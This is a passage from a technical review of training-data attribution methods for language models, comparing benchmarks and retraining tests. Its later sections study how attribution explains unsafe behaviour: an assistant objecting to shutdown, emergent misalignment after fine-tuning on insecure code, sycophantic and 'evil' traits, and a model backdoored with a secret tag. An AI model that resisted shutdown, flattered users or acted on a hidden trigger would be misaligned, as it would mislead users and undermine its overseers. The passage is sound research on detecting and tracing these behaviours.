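Schoenegger and Roth compared the scores of twelve methods but did not test which were right. They fine-tuned seven base models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. The methods fell into groups according to the information they use. Gradient rankings had almost no correlation with embedding rankings, much less than Pezeshkpour and colleagues found with BERT. This pattern changed little between models.

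Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same group, compared with 50% for guessing. Across groups, it exceeded 65% only for pairings of word matching with separate encoders. They advise against substituting a method from one group for a method from another, for example to narrow down the candidates before a calculation that needs more compute.

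Schoenegger and Roth found a negligible rank correlation between influence-function scores and plain gradient scores, yet each could predict well which of two documents ranked higher by the other. They interpret this seemingly paradoxical result as agreement about individual pairs without agreement about the whole ranking. For a single query, however, these two kinds of agreement are nearly the same. Kendall's τ, one of the correlations they report, is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If 75% of the pairs agree, τ is 0.5.

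This is probably because their prediction test fits a new weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that exactly reverses the other's order therefore gets a perfect score. If the order is reversed for only some queries, the positive and negative correlations cancel out in the average while the accuracy stays high. A reversed list is useless for finding the most helpful documents, so the high accuracy is weak evidence that one method could replace the other.

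Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to check the scores, so none of these results measure the effect on a model. Two methods can agree and both be wrong. They can also choose different documents whose deletion harms a model by a similar amount, as embeddings and gradients did in the sentiment experiment with BERT.

### Categories, facts and the choice of token

RepSim probably succeeds with categories and fails elsewhere partly because of where its vector is taken. Li and colleagues used the final layer at the last token of the response, where the hidden state may reflect the kind of response more than its content. Schoenegger and Roth saw signs of this when they read 60 pairs of nearest-neighbour lists. For maths and code, RepSim often grouped examples that shared an answer format but had no obvious link in subject. In general instruction data, RepSim, raw gradients and a separate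 encoder could all place refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's knowledge cutoff.

That is useful for explaining why a model refuses or complies, but much less useful for tracing a single fact. "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and "The capital of Germany is Berlin" have the same structure and end at the same point, so their last-token vectors may be almost identical. A category test on capital cities would count either as a correct match for the other. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* used invented facts and counted only the right fact as a match, and the same version of RepSim found almost none of the evidence.

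Changing the token doesn't seem to be enough to fix this. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of building a vector from the last layer and chose the average over all tokens, which had an LDS of only 0.04. The choice of layer may matter more. The vectors that worked for BERT came from just before a classifier's output, where fine-tuning had trained them to separate the same classes used in the test. Next-token training doesn't require texts with the same influence to have similar vectors.

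## Datasets built to separate shared wording from cause

BM25 tends to do well on real facts because most involve named people and places, and names are rare words. A sentence saying where Mishal Husain works will almost always contain "Mishal Husain", so finding it doesn't show whether a method has traced the cause of an answer or just matched her name.

Researchers have tried to separate shared wording from cause by changing the data. They can edit the evidence so that it shares fewer words with the query, add documents that copy the query's wording but lack the answer, delete the evidence and retrain the model, or disguise the query. Four projects have each used one of these methods. Three of them tested BM25 and got very different results.

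### Swapping the answers in the evidence

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier fact-tracing benchmarks reward shared wording, and they built one meant to avoid this. They started with short factual prompts and chose 20 pairs of answers to swap. For one pair, they replaced "Italy" with "Canada" in half of the training examples whose true answer was Italy, so the model learned, for example, that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. They mixed in 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 examples, and fine-tuned three models.

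The models also gave swapped answers to prompts they had not trained on. For the prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in", a model answered "Canada" instead of "Italy". Llama-3.1-8B gave the swapped answer to 44% of such prompts, compared with 2% without this training, so the examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour. The queries are the prompts for which a model gave the swapped answer in all five runs. For each query, a method has to find the training examples that contain the same swap.

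The table gives recall at 50 and the results of a retraining test. For that test, the researchers removed each method's top ten examples per entity, retrained the model and counted how many queries still got the swapped answer, so a lower number is better.

| Method | Recall, Pythia-1B | Recall, Llama-3.2-1B | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | Swapped answers left, Pythia-1B | Swapped answers left, Llama-3.2-1B | Swapped answers left, Llama-3.1-8B |
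|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| RepSim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 15.5% | 19.4% | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 15.5% | 14.8% | – |

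Jiao and colleagues' recall figures are more mixed than their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat BM25 and RepSim. On Llama-3.2-1B, RepSim found more of the evidence than Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC did. On the 8-billion-parameter model, RepSim tied with the best gradient method, and Grad-Dot scored below BM25.

BM25's relative position still changed a great deal. On a small version of FTRACE that the same researchers built for comparison, it had a recall of 0.78 to 0.87, while no gradient method got above 0.26. They attribute the difference to shared wording. Part of the difference may instead come from the number of supporting examples. Their FTRACE facts had ten each, which fit easily into a top 50, but each swap has about 62 on average, so even a perfect list of 50 would have a recall of only about 0.8.

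### Does the swap handicap BM25?

The swap removes most of the shared wording that BM25 relies on. The query about Pietro Ferrero and the sentence about caciocavallo share little except the answer, "Canada", which would also appear in a true statement about Canada. The two texts are related because their subjects are both actually Italian, but neither text mentions Italy. A method can connect them only if it uses some information about Italian cheese and businessmen.

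Beating BM25 on this task is therefore good evidence that a method detects more than shared words, but weaker evidence that it detects causes, because general knowledge might be enough. A separate text encoder that knew caciocavallo and Ferrero are both Italian could find the evidence without access to the model, but the factual task doesn't include such an encoder for comparison. RepSim's score on the largest model also suggests that similarity of meaning could account for much of a method's success on this task.

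Some overlap in wording must also have remained, because BM25 usually ranked a correct example at or near the top, though it could not find most of the relevant examples. Its mean reciprocal rank was between 0.68 and 0.83, whereas a random order would give about 0.05. On Pythia-1B, it did about as well by this measure as every gradient method except Grad-Cos.

The retraining test gives better evidence about causes. On the largest model, RepSim and Grad-Cos had the same recall, but removing the examples RepSim selected left 20% of the swapped answers in place, while removing the examples Grad-Cos selected left 1%. Grad-Cos apparently found the swapped examples that had the most effect.

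This test has no control models retrained with nothing removed or with random examples removed, so retraining alone may explain some of the lost answers. The weaker models also had few queries. Pythia-1B gave the swapped answer to only 9% of about 275 held-out prompts, which left at most 25 queries, and the gap between LESS and BM25 on that model is one or two queries. The 8-billion-parameter model had up to 120 queries, so its much larger gap is less likely to be due to chance.

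### Invented facts and decoys that copy the query

CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, instead leaves the query's rare words in the evidence and surrounds the evidence with other documents. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents that state it.

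In the function bindings task, each fact describes an imaginary function, such as f7, which returns v7 for any number. Both names are new tokens that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the fact documents, each 109 to 170 words long, in seven styles, including a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a file of software tests. A typical query is "The output of f7(67) is". The fact documents never use the phrase "the output of" or show an input between 1 and 100, the range used in the queries, so the model has to apply the fact instead of repeating a string.

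A harder version of this task adds one distractor for every fact document. A typical distractor is the single line "The output of g7(45) is v7". It copies the query's template and ends in the correct answer, but is about a different function.

The other task, rule routings, teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues. One rule sends a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue if it doesn't. Each document gives the rule and eight worked cases. The query uses a new noun, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties. This task has no distractors, because each rule has its own property words and the researchers found it hard to write convincing ones.

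The main experiments use 50 facts and vary the number of documents per fact, up to 50. The table gives Recall@N averaged over those settings. The standard versions average the score over all of a document's tokens. Except for TRAK, the adjusted versions use negative log-odds and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens. TRAK has no per-token scores, and its adjusted version only drops the factor of 1 − p.

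| Method | Function bindings | With distractors | Rule routings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC, adjusted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-Dot, standard | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Grad-Dot, adjusted | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| TrackStar, standard | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| TrackStar, adjusted | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
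| TRAK, standard | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, adjusted | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

BM25 beat every standard gradient method on every task, usually by a wide margin. It also runs in seconds on an ordinary processor. For the largest collection, which has 5,000 documents, computing the EK-FAC, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos scores together took about 39 hours on one graphics processor.

### Why BM25 survives the distractors

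BM25 gives little weight to the words that the distractors copy from the query. With 50 documents per fact, the collection has 5,000 documents, of which 50 contain "f7" and at least half contain "output". Under the Lucene formula, the IDF is 4.6 for "f7" and at most 0.7 for "output". A fact document repeats "f7" several times, and the distractors never contain it.

BM25's few mistakes may come from the input numbers. If the query asks about f7(67), about one distractor in 100 also contains 67, but no fact document does. BM25 scores those distractors higher because they share another rare word with the query.

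A harder test for BM25 would use documents that name f7 without giving its value, such as a note that "f7 was added to the library last spring". The anti-documents in *DataDignity* work this way. Rule routings are also easy for BM25, because a query that lists "torn", "heavy", "locked" and "red strap" shares those words with the documents for only one rule. The researchers call for future datasets in which shared wording is not a reliable shortcut.

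The comparison may also disadvantage the gradient methods a little. Fine-tuning on function bindings changed the embeddings of the new tokens, but these embeddings were excluded from every gradient score. Embedding gradients behave much like word matching, so including them might have given the gradient methods some of BM25's advantage.

### Dilution over tokens

CATT's fact documents contain about 240 tokens, but only a few of them give the function's value. The researchers argue that those few tokens carry the useful signal and that averaging over the whole document dilutes it. They tested this by scoring every token separately. Under cross-entropy, the ten highest-scoring positions in a function-binding document contained the answer token about as often as expected by chance, or less. Under negative log-odds, they contained it 5 to 11 times as often.

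Rule routings showed the same pattern. In one document that taught the right rule, the item names scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under negative log-odds, the queue names scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

The results for different ways of combining token scores show how much each change contributes:

| Loss and combination | EK-FAC, function bindings | EK-FAC, with distractors | EK-FAC, rule routings | Grad-Dot, function bindings | Grad-Dot, with distractors | Grad-Dot, rule routings |
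|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, sum | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Negative log-odds, average | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Negative log-odds, sum | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Negative log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

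Changing the loss alone raised both methods' scores to at least 0.99 on function bindings without distractors, even though the average still included every irrelevant token. The poor scores in that setting came mainly from cross-entropy, which gives almost no weight to an answer the model predicts confidently.

With distractors present, document length caused most of the remaining trouble. If each mention of v7 scores 6 and every other token scores 0, a 12-token distractor that mentions v7 once averages 0.5. A 240-token fact document that mentions it five times averages 0.125, so it ranks lower. Summing the scores instead gives the fact document 30 and the distractor 6. This is consistent with the result for EK-FAC, which rose from 0.18 to 0.99 when the researchers replaced the average with the sum and kept every token.

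Dilution by irrelevant tokens is therefore only part of the explanation. Adding up scores works well in CATT because the fact documents are similar in length and the distractors are short, but in a web corpus it would favour long pages. Averaging the top ten tokens avoids both dilution and the bias towards long pages. It also helped on rule routings beyond what the loss achieved, so it may be the safer choice where lengths vary.

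The same bias probably explains why TrackStar did so badly with distractors even after the adjustments. TrackStar scales each document's gradient to unit length, which the researchers expect to favour short documents, though they haven't checked this. TRAK's factor of 1 − p favours the distractors by about 20 to 1 or more, enough to put one first for every query. A distractor contains a random function name and a random number that the model can't predict, so its factor is about 0.17 to 0.20. The model has nearly memorised the fact documents, so their factor is below 0.01.

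### What CATT leaves open

CATT varies one property of the data at a time, but this sometimes changes the training in other ways too. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the recall of standard TRAK fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and that of EK-FAC from 0.70 to 0.45. The researchers kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model trained on a single document 200 times, but on each of 50 documents only 4 times. The fall in recall could come from redundancy, less memorisation or both.

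The adjustments are also partly fitted to the benchmark, because the researchers used it to find them. Only one of them, negative log-odds, clearly helped on FTRACE-TREX as well.

A more basic concern is that CATT's distractors may influence the model's answers. CATT counts them as wrong because they don't state the fact, so it tests whether documents support an answer rather than whether they influence it. But training on a line such as "The output of g7(45) is v7" teaches the model the query's template and makes v7 more likely in that position. Models trained on the same fact documents without any distractors were more accurate on average at every number of documents per fact, so the distractors as a whole didn't help. But the researchers report no test that removed only some of them, for example those ending in v7, and checked the answers about f7. A method that ranks these distractors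 high may have failed, or it may have found a real influence that the benchmark doesn't count.

Fine-tuning also harmed the models. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to 31.5% after training on function bindings, and to 19.7% when the data included distractors. Gradients in models that have changed this much may differ from those in ordinary fine-tuned models.

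### Training with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues first used their pairs of full and filtered models to check that the relevant training sentences mattered. For each property, such as a fact or a point of grammar, they kept only the queries that the full model got right and the model trained without those sentences got wrong. They then compared how well BM25, K-FAC, TrackStar and GradSim (Grad-Cos on compressed gradients) found sentences with that property among about 5 million.

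Besides facts, they tested four points of English grammar. Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows results for the largest models, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and gives precision at 10 for the best of the three attribution methods.

| Grammar point | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Precision at 10 | BM25 in comparison |
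|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | Far ahead, at 100% |
| Question word order | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% | Level |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% | Behind |
| "There are" with quantifiers | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Behind |

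Filtering brought accuracy down to about chance on three of the four points, which is direct evidence that the removed sentences taught the model the rule. The exception is "there are", where the filter may have missed some sentences. (The test for question word order belongs to a group that linguists call wh-island effects.)

These scores come from a contrast ranking, in which the researchers score each training sentence against the correct example and against the incorrect one, then rank sentences by the difference. For reflexives, this reduces BM25 to little more than a search for "himself". Almost any sentence that contains "himself" has the property, so BM25's perfect score follows from how the task is defined.

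BM25 cannot use that shortcut for "I'm not playing anymore", because the correct example differs from the incorrect one only in the word "not", which appears in many sentences unrelated to "anymore". The gradient methods did better here, so they must have responded to how words combine and not just to which words are present.

Even so, the gradient methods often matched exact words. Some of the sentences K-FAC retrieved had the right property but used a different word from the query's, such as "themselves" instead of "himself". These made up fewer than 3% of the retrieved sentences with the right property for reflexives and question word order, about 11% for "there are", and about 30% for words that need a negative.

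### Why BM25 lost on facts

On facts, the best attribution method had a precision at 10 of at most 35% for the model trained on a general corpus and 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. BM25 usually scores higher than attribution methods, but here it scored lower, probably because of the contrast ranking.

BM25 can score a training sentence against the correct sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and the incorrect sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Germany", then subtract the second score from the first. A training sentence that names both Warsaw and Poland gets the same points for "Warsaw" each time, so the subtraction leaves only the points for "Poland". A sentence of the same length that mentions Poland but not Warsaw therefore gets exactly the same final score. Gradient scores don't cancel as neatly, because changing the answer changes the model's error and therefore the whole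 gradient of the query.

Sindlinger and colleagues give this explanation themselves, and BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the correct sentence alone. Ranking by a single sentence is also the more realistic test, because someone investigating a model's output usually has no matching wrong version of it and may not know whether it is true. For reflexives and words that need a negative, however, the attribution methods needed the contrast between the correct and wrong sentences to do well, so their scores in those two categories may be too optimistic for ordinary use.

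The scoring of facts is also strict, since a sentence counts as a hit only if it names both entities. Two thirds of K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model named just one. The filtered model's training data also lacked many such sentences, so some of these misses may be sentences the model learned from. Others look like side effects of scaling gradients to unit length. About 22% of the top ten were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which a single name makes up most of the text.

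A larger weakness is that each model comes from a single training run, and the full and filtered models saw their data in different orders. Some facts will therefore count as "learned from the evidence" only because the filtered model happened not to learn them. This matters more for facts, where filtering cut accuracy by less than 4 points, than for grammar, where it cut accuracy by up to 32. Using these wrongly counted facts as queries would lower every method's precision on facts, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

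### Disguising the question

The tests in *DataDignity* change the query and keep the evidence the same. A small text encoder needed both the question and the answer in its query when the question was plain, but it did far better with the answer alone when many of the question's words were swapped for unrelated ones.

An untrained encoder can therefore perform very well or very poorly on the same articles, depending on the question's wording and which part of the exchange is used as the query. ScoringModel usually did better than the untrained baselines, perhaps because training on anti-documents taught it to ignore misleading similarity. BM25 was not among the baselines, so these results don't show how it would compare. It might do fairly well on disguised questions if the answer still contained an article's invented names, since unrelated words that appear nowhere in the collection would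 add nothing to its scores.

### Where the four projects agree and conflict

In the three projects that tested it, BM25 does very well when the evidence keeps a word from the query that few other documents contain, as with CATT's function names and "himself". It does badly when the researchers remove that word from the evidence, as in DATE-LM, or cancel it out, as in the contrast ranking for facts. How BM25 ranks against attribution methods therefore depends partly on how the dataset was built.

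RepSim's results conflict much more sharply. It tied for the best recall on DATE-LM's largest model but found almost nothing in CATT, probably because of the length of the documents. DATE-LM's examples are single short statements that end in the answer, so the hidden state at the last token has a good chance of reflecting the fact. CATT's documents are pages of mixed prose, code and tables, and their last token may have little to do with the function's value. CATT's distractors do end in the answer, after the same words as the query, and RepSim ranked them above the real evidence every time.

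Results also differ on whether scaling gradients to unit length helps. It helped in DATE-LM, where Grad-Cos beat Grad-Dot on all three models. In CATT with distractors, using negative log-odds over the whole document, Grad-Cos had a recall of 0.44 and Grad-Dot only 0.05. When the researchers kept just the top ten tokens, Grad-Dot reached 0.99, while TrackStar, which also scales gradients, stayed at 0.13. Scaling seems to help against documents with unusually large gradients and hurt when the decoys are very short. Results for curvature corrections are also mixed. EK-FAC was far better than Grad-Dot in CATT's standard comparison, and K-FAC was better than GradSim on all four points of grammar, but in DATE-LM, EK-FAC and Grad-Dot had almost the same recall.

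None of DATE-LM's factual task, CATT, or the grammar and fact experiments tests a separate text encoder. Where gradient methods beat BM25 in these tests, they may have detected a document's effect on the model, or only its meaning, which an encoder can capture without the model. DATE-LM's retraining result for Grad-Cos is the strongest sign that gradients add information about cause, but it comes from one model and one set of swapped answers.

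## Explaining unsafe behaviour

People who investigate unsafe behaviour may want an attribution method to find training examples that look unsafe, such as an answer that explains how to commit a crime. They may also want one to explain behaviour that looks nothing like the training data that caused it, as when a model trained on careless code starts to output claims that AIs should rule over humans.

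Classifiers and embeddings are well suited to finding unsafe text, because a reader can usually recognise it from the text alone. When the training examples that cause an unsafe behaviour share neither its wording nor its subject, tools that only compare texts should fail to find them. Access to the model should help most in these cases, so they are the main test of attribution methods.

### Finding unsafe text

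RepSim was good at finding harmful training data in Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests, but harmful examples made up at least 8% of the data there. In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues set a harder task. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They did this separately with unsafe examples from ToxicChat (97 examples), XSTest-response (66) and JailbreakBench (70). The queries were 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same source.

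Another version added 66 to 121 safe refusals, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. A refusal resembles an unsafe example in subject and in the wording of the request, but presumably trains the model to refuse such requests.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three sources. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 because fewer than 1% of the examples are unsafe. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are language models trained to flag harmful requests and responses. They don't use the fine-tuned models, so each has a single score. For the other methods, the table gives the range over those models.

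| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| RepSim | 0.67–0.99 | 0.50–0.60 |
| LESS | 0.63–0.70 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.57–0.69 | 0.44–0.51 |
| EK-FAC (two smaller models only) | 0.57–0.61 | 0.31–0.33 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.37–0.55 | 0.23–0.33 |

The refusals hardly affected the two best classifiers, but they hurt RepSim and every gradient-based method. On JailbreakBench, Grad-Cos, LESS and EK-FAC had ranked the unsafe examples perfectly for both smaller models, but they scored between 0.37 and 0.60 once the data included refusals. The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals near the top. This looks like a failure even at estimating influence, because refusals should get negative scores if they make a model less likely to comply.

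An investigator usually starts from something the model has said, and attribution from such responses proved even harder. When Jiao and colleagues used unsafe responses from Pythia-1B as queries, all five gradient-based methods scored below 0.01 on XSTest-response and JailbreakBench, about as badly as a random order. The same methods had scored at least 0.48 on XSTest-response and nearly 1 on JailbreakBench with held-out examples as queries. Jiao and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses give noisy gradients. However, the studies of emergent misalignment below got useful rankings from models' own responses.

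Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples that some of the methods ranked highest and retrained the models. The table shows how often the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, then gave a response with the worst possible harm rating.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without RepSim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
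| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary examples only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Removing LESS's selection left the model safer than removing WildGuard's in all nine combinations of model and source, even though WildGuard was better at detection on average. That would make sense if some unsafe examples do more damage than others and LESS finds the damaging ones. But the figures are noisy. On ToxicChat, the model trained without LESS's top 30 was safer than the one trained on no unsafe examples. On JailbreakBench, removing RepSim's top 30 made the model more harmful, though nearly all of those 30 must have been unsafe, given RepSim's detection score of 0.98 there. The percentages average five sets of responses, not several training runs, and there is no comparison with removing random examples.

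Jiao and colleagues didn't run BM25 or a separate text encoder on this task. But their classifier results show that someone who only wants to find overtly unsafe text should start with a good classifier.

### Behaviour that doesn't resemble its cause

In an early example from 2023, Grosse and colleagues ran a query in which an assistant objects to being shut down. The top-ranked passages for their largest model shared little wording with the query but dealt with themes such as survival and machines with humanlike feelings. They took this as a sign that the model was imitating similar behaviour in its training data, not planning to survive. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because they couldn't retrain the model without those passages and a text encoder might also have connected a plea against shutdown with a story about survival.

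Researchers can now run better tests because they can produce one form of unsafe behaviour by fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on 6,000 programming answers with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. Such an answer might paste a website visitor's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker rewrite the command. The models then sometimes gave malicious advice or acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code didn't, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

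A database script shares almost no words with a remark about AIs ruling humans, so BM25 has little basis for matching them. An encoder might do better if it represents both texts as harmful in some general sense.

### Replacing the query with a trait

An influence function starts from one particular output, which may contain many things besides the behaviour that needs explaining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace that output with a direction in the model's hidden states that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Write a(q) for the hidden state at one layer when the model processes the query, and v for the trait direction. The inner product v · a(q) then measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity where the influence function has the gradient of the query's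 loss:

score(z) = ∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The sign depends on convention. The score estimates how much training on z strengthens the trait in the model's response to q.

They also derive two simpler scores as rough approximations. Projection difference leaves out the Hessian and the parameter gradients and compares hidden states:

score(z) = v · (a(training response) − a(model's own response to the same prompt))

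The vector filter keeps only the first term, v · a(training response). Suppose two training responses both measure 5 along the "evil" direction, and the model's own responses to those prompts measure 1 and 5. The vector filter scores both examples 5. Projection difference scores them 4 and 0, because the model already behaves like the second example and has nothing to learn from it. The vector filter is essentially embedding similarity with a trait as the query instead of a text, so it is a useful low-compute baseline for the gradient-based scores.

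Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong answers to school maths problems. They used the fine-tuned model's own most evil or sycophantic responses as the influence queries. They ranked all the training examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the models. A language model then rated the retrained models' responses from 0 to 100 for each trait.

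Removing top-ranked examples weakened the trait, and training on them alone strengthened it. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave a score about ten times higher. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat standard influence functions for both traits on every dataset. The simpler scores did well where the bad data resembled the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. But the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the maths mistakes that made a model more evil, and projection difference was less reliable on that data than the influence-based methods.

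One would expect embedding similarity to fail this way. An arithmetic error doesn't look evil, so it may not have a large component along the "evil" direction. The influence-based methods can still find it, because they estimate how training on the error would change the model's answers to other questions.

Influence functions take considerably more computation than projection difference or the vector filter. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with a standard influence function, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

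Standard influence functions can match the wrong part of an output. In one example, a model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic, using features from another network. The top groups included legal terms, tax relief and dining under standard influence, but historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. Removing whole groups by their Concept Influence scores also changed the model's evil score more than removing them by their standard influence scores.

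A smaller experiment tested the case where an investigator doesn't know what to search for. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story model to produce hostile text whenever the prompt contained a secret tag. They compared the model's internal features before and after training, and used the new features as the directions for Concept Influence. The method found the responsible examples without being given the tag, with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.95. BM25 could find all of them instantly, but only if the investigator already knew the tag.

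The simplest score did best on real fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. This raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8. Toxic conversations can be recognised from their text, so this test is closer to finding unsafe text than to explaining an unexpected behaviour.

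The study didn't test BM25 or a separate text encoder. Its results support using gradients over one kind of hidden-state similarity when the data is far from the trait, but they don't show how well methods that use only the text would perform.

### Why separating bad data from good is a weak test

Half of each dataset in the main experiments was harmless, so a method could do well just by recognising the harmful half. If a dataset has 6,000 harmless and 6,000 harmful examples, removing 2,400 of the harmful ones at random cuts their share from 50% to 37.5%, and the retrained model will probably behave better. This doesn't require any information about the model or about which harmful examples did the most damage. Similarly, a subset of only harmful examples should produce a worse model than a half-harmless dataset, however the researchers chose those examples.

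If all 12,000 examples were bad, removing any 2,400 would leave only bad examples. A method could then beat random removal only by finding differences among the bad examples. A classifier that correctly labelled them all "harmful" would not help choose which ones to remove, unless its confidence scores carried extra information.

### Ranking one piece of bad advice above another

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used the all-bad version for their main experiment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B separately on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had a language model rate the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned. About 45% of answers from the model trained on career advice were misaligned,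 while more than 95% of the original model's answers were rated as aligned.

To build the query, they weighted each answer's gradient by the answer's rating minus the average rating for that question. If three answers are rated 8, 5 and 2, the weights are 3, 0 and −3. The query gradient then reflects what separates good answers from bad ones, and features common to all the answers, such as being in English, tend to cancel out. They compared this gradient with each training example's gradient, using EK-FAC or plain Grad-Cos.

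In the main removal experiment, Paulo and colleagues deleted 20% of the career advice and retrained the model 12 times for each selection, varying the starting parameters and data order. The figures are approximate.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None, or a random selection | 45% |
| Highest influence | 40% |
| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
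| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The influence scores separated the examples much better than WildGuard's confidence that they were harmful. The other two datasets gave similar results, with EK-FAC only slightly ahead of Grad-Cos. An example's length and training loss were poor predictors. Repeating some of the remaining data, so that every model trained for the same number of steps, made almost no difference.

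Redundancy in the data limits how large this 5-point drop could be. A random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, made a model as misaligned as the full dataset did, so deleting a fifth can't do much, however well a method chooses. Training on small selections shows more clearly how much the choice of examples matters. Depending on which 5% the researchers used, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%. When they sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained on one group at a time, the top group gave a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points below. The groups in between mostly followed the same order, so the scores are informative throughout the ranking, not just at its ends.

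Models trained on the lowest-ranked 20% gave bad advice in the training domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. They learned the narrow behaviour less thoroughly, which may partly explain why it spread less.

Paulo and colleagues also tested the difference between recognising bad data and ranking it, using a dataset they made of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard told the halves apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing EK-FAC's selections changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing WildGuard's. EK-FAC apparently selected advice that had more effect on the model's behaviour, even though less of it was bad.

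### Could a better reader of the text do as well?

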